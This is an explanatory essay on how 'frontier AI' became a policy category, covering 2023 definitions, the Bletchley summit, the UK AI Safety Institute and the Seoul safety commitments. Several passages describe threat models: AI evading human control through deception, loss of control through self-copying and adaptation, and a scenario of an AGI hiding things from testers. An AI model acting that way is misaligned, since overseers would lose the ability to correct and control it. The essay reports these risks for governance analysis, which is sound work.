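# "Frontier AI" as a policy category: origin, definitions and political uses

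## Models, computing power and the vocabulary of early 2023

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models of the day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Once a legislature writes the term into a statute, its definition determines which companies have duties under the law.

Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, counted seven frontier models from seven companies in May 2026 and noted that each new generation changes the list. Lawmakers have struggled with changing technology before. According to the literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, US export controls in the 1990s first set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to revise it six times within a decade as chips improved. The review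 calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", in which a law relies on a proxy that turns out to be a poor guide to the danger lawmakers had in mind. A rule's wording can also leave a loophole. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

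### Training a foundation model and adapting it

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training is the process of setting those numbers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a report by more than a hundred researchers, most at Stanford University, gave the name "foundation model" to any model that developers train on broad data and that they or others can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

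The first stage, pretraining, works like a fill-in-the-blank exercise. A program takes a sentence from a huge store of text, hides one word ("I like ___ sprouts" is the Stanford example) and has the network predict it. The program then compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. After enough repetitions, the network reproduces grammar, many facts and some patterns of reasoning, since all of these improve its predictions. The GPT models of the American company OpenAI work on the same principle but predict the next word instead of a missing one. Developers could scale this method up so far because the text already contains the answers, which avoids the cost of paying people to label examples that limited earlier methods.

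A pretrained model still has to be adapted to particular tasks. Developers can do this by fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training on examples of the behaviour they want. A hospital might fine-tune a model on several thousand of its discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the house style. Users can also describe a task in a prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Bommasani and colleagues linked this second method to model size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the larger model could take on a new task from a prompt alone, although its developers had neither trained it for this nor expected it. This matters for regulation because, if abilities can appear that nobody planned, an official cannot tell what a model can do from what its makers built it for.

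The Stanford group chose the term "foundation model" partly because a building's safety depends on its foundation. The group considered "language model" too narrow, since some of these models also handle images, and thought "general-purpose model" failed to convey that the models are unfinished until somebody adapts them. By 2021 almost all leading language systems were adaptations of a handful of models, and Bommasani and colleagues warned that a bias in one of them could turn up in everything built on it.

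Their definition of a foundation model, however, sets no minimum level of ability. BERT, a Google model used as one of the signals in the company's search engine, is a foundation model, and so is the far larger GPT-3. The term describes how developers make and use a model, so it could not by itself identify the most capable ones.

### Training compute, distillation and open weights

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. Sexton compares it to counting how many times the beads on an abacus move during a calculation. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is different from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it carries out per second.

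For text models, a common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. A model of GPT-3's size, with 175 billion parameters, that trains on 300 billion tokens would need about

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which is a large part of compute's appeal to lawmakers. They later wrote thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP into European and American laws. But compute is an input to training and doesn't directly measure a model's ability. Two teams using the same amount of compute can produce quite different models if one has better data or methods.

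Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the link between training compute and ability. A small company might put a million questions to a leading chatbot and train its own smaller, cheaper model on the answers. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability, at least on the kinds of questions asked, with far less training compute.

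A trained model's weights are stored in a file. Many companies keep this file on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. Other developers publish the file, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and fine-tune. A company may do both. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a blog post of February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman mentioned both paid access and open release as ways to spread the use of AI. A company that hosts its model can later block a customer or withdraw the model altogether. Once people have copied published weights, the developer cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy can try to train away the model's safeguards.

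### AGI and superintelligence

The companies that built these models most often called what they hoped to build next artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term that had no agreed definition in early 2023. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman's post of February 2023 describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The charter's definition requires autonomy and sets an economic test that one could in principle check occupation by occupation, while the later definition has no obvious test.

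Definitions of AGI outside OpenAI often set a lower bar. Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* collects several. The journalist Hal Hodson defines AGI as a hypothetical program that does intellectual tasks as well as a person or better. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, requires flexible and general intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to those of humans. Sébastien Bubeck and his co-authors require reasoning, planning and learning from experience at human level or above. A system that only equals people could therefore be AGI under Hodson's definition but not under OpenAI's. Brookings judged that the systems of 2023 were nowhere near meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter.

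Philosophers used the term "superintelligence" before companies did. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people at almost everything, from creative scientific work to wisdom and dealing with others. He left open what it would run on and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, even though they can do things that no individual can. As he pointed out, one cannot hold a conversation with the scientific community.

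OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, uses "superintelligence" for "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) reported that the company's blog had used the word only twice in eight years, both times in 2023. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023) treated AGI as another name for superintelligence, contrary to OpenAI's definition.

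Both terms were awkward to use in a statute because they referred to systems that, by most accounts, nobody had yet built. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that a term that sounds speculative can delay regulation, even when that impression is misleading. The paper also gives a reason to use such terms, which is that several companies say they are trying to build AGI, and the public can question that aim only if somebody names it.

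### Regulating a use and regulating a model

European officials had instead started with what people do with AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the first draft of the EU's AI Act, addressed the risks of "specific uses of AI" and sorted them into four levels. At the top level, it banned practices such as social scoring by governments and subliminal manipulation, according to the National Law Review's summary. The next level, "high-risk" uses, was legal but restricted, and included running critical infrastructure, deciding who gets into a school, and recruiting or dismissing staff. Chatbots, an example of limited risk, had only minimal transparency duties, as Pingen (2021) noted in the law journal *eucrim*, and spam filters fell outside the rules.

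The other terms used in this period expressed approval. The European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), the press release for the same draft, promised to make Europe a hub for "trustworthy" AI, and companies and researchers spoke in much the same way of "responsible" AI. Such words describe the kind of AI people want, at any level of ability. Both a spam filter and the most powerful model in the world can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, so these words would not help a legislator single out particular models.

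The 2021 draft assigns duties according to what a system is used for, so the same model can fall under different rules. For example, a software firm might sell a tool that ranks job applicants by sending each CV to a large AI company's chatbot model and asking for a score out of ten. The tool is a high-risk system because the draft's list of high-risk uses includes screening and filtering applications, and the firm would have to meet the requirements for such systems. If a shop uses the same model on its website to answer questions about deliveries, the shop's chatbot is a limited-risk system, and the main duty is to tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

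A rule on models would apply to the AI company before anyone had thought of a hiring tool. It might require the company to guard the weights against theft, report accidents to an authority, or test whether the model can help plan a cyberattack. These duties would apply whether the model was later used to read CVs or write poems.

There is a good case for starting with uses. Bommasani and colleagues conceded that it is easier to reason about the social effects of a particular system with known users than about those of a foundation model that might be put to almost any use. A firm with a hiring tool can check whether it gives women lower scores than men with the same record. Testing the underlying model in advance could not settle this, because the result also depends on the prompt and the applicants.

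But the firm did not choose the training data and usually cannot retrain the model from scratch. If the bias comes from the model, every other hiring tool built on it may share the fault, and only the AI company can correct it at the source. A use-based law may also not reach a model's ability to write malicious code until somebody has exploited it, because no customer will declare that as an intended use.

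Neither kind of rule covers everything. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021) agreed that AI at work belonged in the high-risk class but found the draft far from sufficient to protect workers. Sexton argues that rules on models miss the "agents" that developers build around a model to operate a computer on a user's behalf. He also points to laws that concern neither the model nor the product. The US Take It Down Act, for example, makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, whatever tool the offender used.

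### The spring of 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a clear advance on the model behind the original ChatGPT. According to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*, GPT-4 prompted an open letter that called for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so its threshold was relative to the best model then available. At the end of May, leading researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

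By this time, executives were themselves asking for regulation. Altman told the US Congress in mid-May that AI urgently needed rules. He had already written in a February post that major governments should have insight into training runs "above a certain scale". OpenAI's post of 22 May proposed an international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, with power to inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would remain free of such licences and audits. The three founders thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies and did not want to "water down" the focus on far stronger ones. The proposal was to regulate models, and only the most powerful ones, which OpenAI itself expected to build. Its current products would have fallen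 outside the special regime.

Governments now had to decide what to regulate. The EU's 2021 draft had no category for GPT-4 itself, which could be part of a limited-risk chatbot or a high-risk hiring tool, and European legislators were still arguing over how to include such models. Congress was holding hearings but had passed no general AI law. The existing terms were not much help either, since "foundation model" covered BERT as well as GPT-4, and there was no system that most people agreed was "AGI".

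## Where "frontier AI" came from and what it was defined to mean

In 2023, "frontier AI" became a common name for the most capable AI models. Researchers, companies and the American and British governments defined it or a similar term within a few months of one another. The definitions differ even on whether GPT-4, then the best general-purpose model on the market, belonged to the category.

### The phrase before 2023

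In *Frontier AI*, a 2023 post on the blog Making Science Public, the linguist Brigitte Nerlich traced the phrase through dictionaries and news archives. The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI", but it defined the adjective "frontier" as "at the forefront or cutting edge of research or technology". Its two examples are a passage about guided missiles from a 1955 issue of the American magazine *Ordnance* and a 2018 tweet that lists artificial intelligence, blockchain and biometrics among the "frontier technologies" that could help with health and development.

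Nerlich also searched the news database Nexis from 2006 onwards. Hundreds of results were irrelevant because journalists often linked AI with the "next" or "final" frontier. The phrase itself appeared around 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that China's science minister, Wan Gang, had promised to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, the trade publication *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Academic uses were rare, and the earliest Nerlich found were two 2019 articles by Chinese researchers, one on medicine and one on finance. The finance article counted expert systems, a decades-old technique, among the "frontier artificial intelligence technologies".

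In these examples "frontier" means little more than "advanced", and it doesn't refer to a particular set of models. Wan's "frontier AI-related science issues" are scientific problems at the frontier, which need not involve especially powerful systems. The medical article called for special guidelines on "frontier AI applications", so the phrase had some connection with regulation before 2023, but those guidelines would have applied to uses in hospitals.

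### Whether OpenAI coined the term

In October 2023, shortly before Britain's international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Jack Stilgoe, an academic who writes on responsible innovation, claimed on Twitter that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, asked him for a source. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the first proper definition he could find was in a paper with many co-authors, a few of them from OpenAI, and that he understood people had used the term earlier.

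*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, appeared on 6 July 2023. Four of its 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two listed Google DeepMind and one listed Microsoft. The two corresponding authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and Brookings. OpenAI published the paper on its website at the same time.

Anderljung and colleagues quote an earlier definition in a footnote. It comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper whose lead author, Toby Shevlane, worked at Google DeepMind. The paper applied the term to models that are both "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and different from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Companies had not yet settled on one term. A policy specialist quoted in *What term to use for AI in different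 policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled that Microsoft's May 2023 policy paper used "highly capable foundation model" and variants of it.

Stilgoe's claim is wrong about the phrase, which was in print by 2018, and there is no good evidence for it as a claim about the policy term. A weaker version is true, since people at OpenAI helped write the July definition and the company helped circulate it.

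### The definitions of 2023

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities sufficient to pose "severe risks to public safety". Their examples include evading human control through deception and enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed would have to start before anyone knew what a model could do. They did not think the models then in use were this dangerous, but they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might be. They conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a law.

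On 21 July the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, on issues including safety testing and protecting model weights. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mention particular models cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document's examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien (2023) took this line as a definition of frontier models, which would exclude GPT-4 even though the White House document lists it as part of the frontier.

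Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body for companies that build such models. Their joint statement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defines frontier models as large, versatile systems that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model, yet the Forum required its members to "develop and deploy" frontier models. The founders presumably meant models that surpassed their predecessors when released.

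In September the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold for a second round of pledges. To be covered, a model now had to be more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". So a company two years behind OpenAI would take on duties for each new best model of its own, even if that model added nothing to what the industry could already do.

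The British government used two definitions that autumn. When it renamed its expert taskforce on AI in September, it borrowed July's danger-based definition almost word for word. For the summit, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) instead defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The document acknowledges drawing on existing definitions by "civil society and corporate actors", and its definition closely resembles the Forum's. The important change is the word "match", which brought existing models into the category. A companion discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. It excludes AlphaGo, which plays a board game, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the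 image generator DALL·E 3, because none of them can do as many kinds of task.

Even so, a third British paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), used the definition inconsistently. It said that future systems would need better memory, planning and autonomy, among other things, to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". But the definition included any model that matched the most advanced models of 2023, so those models already met it. The sentence makes sense only if "Frontier AI" here means some future level of ability. The paper also notes that most definitions of AGI would require the abilities it lists.

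### Most capable, dangerous or new

These texts mix three meanings of "frontier". The word can refer to the most capable models at present, to models able to cause severe harm, however they compare with others, or to models that go beyond anything that exists. All three meanings can fit the same model just before its release, when it is stronger than its rivals and nobody yet knows everything it can do. After a year on sale, the model may fit some of them but not others. In July 2023 people were thinking mostly about models at the pre-release stage, which may be why the differences attracted little notice.

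In the July paper, Anderljung and colleagues disagreed among themselves about how to define frontier AI. A definition based on danger keeps a rule close to its purpose, public safety, but they noted that an official must then judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the law applies to it. Some of them preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at "novel and broad AI capabilities". A regulator might apply this definition to any model trained with more compute than the systems already in use. Nobody would have to assess danger first, but the rule would also cover some harmless models.

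An appendix to the paper discusses how frontier AI could be defined in law. Developers should be able to tell before training whether a planned model will be covered, so the definition cannot depend only on tests of the finished model. It should also exclude models that there is no good reason to consider dangerous. These requirements conflict because no reliable method existed for predicting a model's dangerous abilities from its design. One option in the appendix is a compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, although models below it become more capable as methods improve.

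Another option combines novelty with danger. Suppose regulators have tested model A thoroughly and found no dangerous abilities. Any model they expect to perform worse than A is then exempt, and a planned model B that should perform better is covered. If B also passes its tests, the threshold rises to B and the rules cover fewer models. Ranking A and B beforehand is difficult. B might use less compute than A but better data or a more efficient algorithm, and a regulator may lack the information to judge whether the difference matters. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that none of their options was fully satisfying.

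### Hard cases

The table applies four of the definitions, as written, to particular models. The British definition is the one used for the summit, not the one for the taskforce.

| Model | Anderljung and colleagues | White House, July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | UK government, summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in mid-2023, with nothing better on sale | Probably not | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 after stronger models appear | Only if it could cause severe harm | No | No | No |
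| A new model stronger than all others, which tests show to be safe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A small biology model with a dangerous ability | No | No | No | No |
| A new general-purpose model that only equals the best | Only if it could cause severe harm | No | No | Yes |

Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, so it is no longer frontier AI in the relative sense. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* predicted that this would happen after the release of a much more powerful successor. But GPT-4 is still as capable as it was. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better one appears, and by then more people may have access to it. The post therefore warns against governing only the models at the frontier. Defining the category by danger avoids this problem, though Anderljung and colleagues expected that category to change too as society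 improved its defences. For example, an ability to find flaws in software is less dangerous if the software's owners have already fixed them.

Whether the July paper's definition covers the safe model depends on the word "could". Before the tests, the strongest model in the world might well have dangerous abilities, so it meets the definition. If the tests convincingly rule them out, it no longer does. Under the relative meaning, the model stays in the category whatever the results. Keeping it there has some merit, even if it looks like overreach, because tests can miss things. Anderljung and colleagues point out that users have often found abilities in a released model that its developers had not expected, so a finding of safety may not last.

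None of the four definitions covers the small biology model, because they all require some form of general ability. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left out narrow models. They argued that someone who trains a model to make germs more virulent intends or at least foresees the harm, and that more specific laws can deal with that. Their own example suggests that regulators cannot always judge the danger from a developer's intentions. Researchers had a drug-discovery system, ordinarily used to find medicines, search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it proposed more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The British government put "specific narrow AI" with dangerous abilities within the scope of the summit, but did not call it frontier AI.

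The British discussion paper excluded DALL·E 3, but the White House's July commitments could cover it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) thought the commitments would probably not apply to systems with a narrower range of abilities than GPT-4. But the White House had named DALL·E 2 as the frontier in image generation, so a more powerful image generator such as DALL·E 3 would seem to count.

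CNAS noted in July 2023 that the commitments would not apply to a new model only as capable as GPT-4, so a second company could have released one without running the promised tests on it. One argument for this exemption is that a second model of the same strength is less likely to surprise anybody. However, its developer may have weaker safeguards, and two models with the same average score can differ in particular skills. The British government closed this gap by adding "match" to its definition. The White House's September wording closed part of it by covering a new model if it was the best its own company had made.

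### What the word "frontier" suggests

A frontier can be a border between two countries. In the United States it can also mean the edge of settled land, and this sense was later extended to science and progress. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, described science as an "endless frontier" in 1945, and John F. Kennedy called his political programme the "New Frontier". *Captain's Log, Stardate 2023* (2023), a lawyers' commentary in Technology's Legal Edge on the British definition of frontier AI, played on the "final frontier" of *Star Trek* and headed its discussion "A voyage into uncharted space".

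People who wanted rules for powerful models had noticed these associations. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* advised people who speak to policymakers about extreme risks on vocabulary. Its author thought that "frontier" was well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, and that its overtones of discovery might partly explain the name of the Frontier Model Forum. One person he consulted associated the word with American expansion and colonialism. Companies had also adopted the term, so anyone who used it might seem friendlier to the industry than they were. By default he used the plainer "advanced AI", though a speaker would then have to explain how advanced.

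Nerlich was struck by how far the July definition had moved from the older, hopeful sense of "frontier". She compared the word to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, because "frontier" can suggest both pioneering work and existential danger. The British summit glossary included both meanings, describing frontier AI as "offering the most opportunities but also presenting new risks". Stilgoe objected to the emphasis on danger and called the risks under discussion "mostly imaginary".

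The comparison with a border is less apt, because the edge of a technology moves whenever somebody releases a better model, while a national border usually stays in place and a government can guard it. The UK government had defined frontier AI by reference to "today's most advanced models", and it was still working to identify where the frontier was and where it might go next.

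## How the British government and the Bletchley summit made the term official

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, Britain's first official body for large AI models, whose name did not yet include the word "frontier". The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (2023), earmarked the money for infrastructure and public-service procurement, with the first pilots in public services due within six months. The government's reasons were largely economic, as ministers wanted "sovereign" British capability in foundation models and wide use of them across the economy. They valued safety work partly because it would give businesses and the public the confidence to adopt the technology.

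By September, as Britain prepared for the Bletchley summit, the emphasis had changed. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had become the taskforce's chair in June, gave it a new name in his first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). He wrote that an AI system close to human ability at writing software could increase cyber threats, and one better at modelling biology could increase biological threats. "Given these potentially significant frontier risks", the taskforce would now be called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests for such risks, because AI companies might otherwise be "marking their own homework".

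The new name fitted this work better, because a team looking for new dangers has good reason to start with the strongest models. "Frontier" would have been an odd label for April's adoption programme, since a hospital can benefit from a foundation model that is nowhere near the most capable. Hogarth's report is almost entirely about assessing risk. His advisory board included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and Yoshua Bengio, though it also had a family doctor who could speak about medical uses of AI.

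When Hogarth arrived, the responsible department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, he reported, the team had a combined 50 years. Combined years make a team sound more experienced than it is, since ten people with five years each would reach that total. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had also promised the government "deep model access", so that its researchers could examine the companies' models more closely than ordinary customers could.

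### Choosing the summit's subject

The summit was to last two days, with around 100 participants. Many other bodies were already discussing AI, and in its September announcement the UK government listed the UN, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the G20 among them. A meeting about AI in general would have duplicated their work.

In the summit's scope paper, UK government officials focused on two categories of harm that they considered most likely to arise at the frontier. The first was misuse, such as an attacker using a model to help carry out a biological or cyber attack. The second was loss of control over advanced systems that people had meant to align with their values and intentions. Officials left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to national governments and existing international processes, including at the OECD and the G7. They wrote that they did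 not mean to minimise these risks, but Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* that critics objected to the narrow scope.

A diagram of the summit's scope sorts AI systems into four groups. The scope covered frontier AI and narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, but excluded low-risk narrow AI and "sub-frontier foundation models". Officials thus judged narrow systems by how dangerous they were, and general ones by how they compared with the most capable models. A general model slightly behind the best would be out of scope even if it could help with a cyberattack, while a much less versatile biology model could be in scope.

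*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said the British government had defined the summit's scope precisely. It judged the summit a substantive contribution to international governance, but noted that the meeting had moved long-term risks to the front of the debate and caused some controversy.

### The discussion paper and its annexes

A week before the summit, the UK government published a discussion paper on frontier AI with supporting annexes. None of it was official policy. The paper covers more than the summit's agenda, with a section on societal harms such as biased decisions in recruitment and lending, false information and disruption to jobs.

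Its evidence on misuse was modest. Models could give instructions for obtaining biological and chemical materials, but studies had not yet compared people using a model with people using existing tools such as search engines, so nobody could tell how much the models added. In cybersecurity, AI was already saving skilled attackers time and helping criminals write convincing scam messages, though wrong and unhelpful answers still limited its value to them.

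The paper gives two conditions for loss of control. An AI system would have to be disposed to reduce human control, either because a malicious person had instructed it to or because training had given it a goal its developers did not intend. It would also have to be able to succeed despite countermeasures. In 2023 no AI system could keep itself running, copy itself and adapt online without human help, although agents could do some of the tasks involved. The paper calls the catastrophic version of this risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed". Its account of testing, which was ad hoc and had no established standards, is better supported. A government could address this problem without first settling how likely a catastrophe was.

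The UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for the first annex. The annex found insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, though many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. These statements are compatible, because a threat can be highly unlikely without being ruled out.

The annex also describes five possible worlds in 2030:

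- Open-source developers combine several AI systems into autonomous agents, and the pace of change takes many people by surprise.
- Fairly narrow systems automate enough work to raise unemployment and cause a public backlash.
- Many developers release moderately capable systems, and the authorities struggle with widespread fraud and impersonation.
- A company launches what it calls AGI, and testers cannot tell whether the system is hiding something from them.
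- AI disappoints, and investors turn to other technologies.

Officials left out any largely benign future because they wanted to test policies against difficult ones. The second scenario included unemployment, even though the summit had left the broader subject to other forums. The annex also warns that it would be inefficient to focus on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones. A separate report on generative AI drew on intelligence assessments and covered only the period to 2025. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* says the report concluded that the technology would make hostile groups more capable and their attacks more effective.

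### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States, China, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later. Getting the United States and China to endorse the same text on AI was a diplomatic success in itself for Britain.

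The word "frontier" first appears in the fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration. Before that, the governments recognise that AI poses significant risks where it is already used, in housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice. They say that issues such as human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and data protection need attention, and call them all "critically important". The British scope paper had assigned much of this to others.

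The Declaration also defines the frontier more broadly. It starts from the British wording about highly capable general-purpose models, then adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The scope paper had listed dangerous narrow AI separately. The Declaration's definition might cover the small biology model with a dangerous ability, which fell outside all four earlier definitions.

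Whether the biology model counts depends on how one reads the end of the sentence, which keeps the British test of matching or exceeding today's most advanced models. If that test applies to narrow AI, the model counts only if it at least matches the most advanced models, presumably those in its own field, since it could never match GPT-4's range. If the test doesn't apply, almost any narrow system that could cause harm might qualify, including a benefits algorithm that wrongly stops people's payments. A court would have to choose between these readings, but the signatories could leave the question open because no legal duty depended on the answer.

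The Declaration also brought back disinformation as a concern. The governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying risks such as disinformation. Other countries probably asked for at least some of the additions, given how far the opening paragraphs depart from the British plan. But the Declaration does not record who proposed what, and Britain itself had put dangerous narrow AI on the agenda.

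The Bletchley discussions stayed closer to the original scope. In the chair's summary, the UK government reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

The governments agreed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They encouraged companies to be open about their plans for managing dangerous abilities. They also resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. The agreement did not commit any government to pass a law or require any company to submit a model for inspection.

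### The AI Safety Institute

In November 2023 the British government turned the taskforce into a lasting organisation, the AI Safety Institute. *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, lists the institute's priorities as testing advanced models, basic safety research and exchanging information.

By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff. It announced an office in San Francisco and a partnership with its Canadian counterpart in its *Fourth progress report*. The report carries the name AI Security Institute, which the body took in 2025. The institute had also made Inspect, its software for testing models, available to anyone. At the end of 2025 it published findings from evaluations of over 30 leading models since November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural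 Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

The institute is the most lasting result of Britain's work on frontier AI. No British law required such a body, and the government might have built one under another name, but the frontier category made its task manageable. A small new team could hope to test the strongest models of a few companies, but not every hiring tool and chatbot on the market. Those companies could also deal with one specialised public body.

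The arrangement was weak because officials had only the companies' promise of access and no legal power to demand a model. A company that withheld one would have faced embarrassment but no penalty.

### The Seoul commitments

One of the Bletchley summit's objectives was to identify what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the meeting. It also issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance, decide what protection each one required, and be ready to pause if that protection was missing.

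At the next summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in May 2024, sixteen companies turned this advice into a public pledge by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu AI.

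The law firm Freshfields set out the duties in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Each company would publish a framework describing how it measures the risks of its frontier models and the thresholds at which it would consider those risks "intolerable" unless it reduced them. If it could not keep a risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies were to publish details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

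Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives a biology graduate substantial help in making a known pathogen. It has volunteers attempt parts of the work with and without the model. If the model makes a large difference, the company must add safeguards, such as blocking certain answers, and check that they work. If the safeguards fail, it must not release the model. Under the commitments, each company chooses its own threshold and decides what counts as substantial help, so two companies could get the same result from the same test and reach different decisions.

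According to the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul summit*, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop proposals for common thresholds before the meeting in France. They named two AI abilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state groups to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. China took part in the discussions but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this time, while Mexico signed for the first time.

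The companies' record is mixed. Four more firms later joined the original sixteen. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, about ten months after the deadline. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was called ARC Evals when it became one of the taskforce's first partners. Its separate index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without a framework, three of them Chinese: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

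Twelve out of twenty probably overstates what Seoul achieved, because companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, before either summit. A company can also have a policy without committing to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found that a company combining the best practices of all its peers would reach 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. Many of the promises were so vague that an outsider could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

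The commitments were voluntary, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported, so the companies without a framework broke no law. Britain had persuaded firms from several continents to accept publicly that some models might be too dangerous to release, but it had no power to stop them from releasing one. The bill that might have created binding duties had not been published.

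## Whether "frontier AI" stood in for talk of AGI and superintelligence

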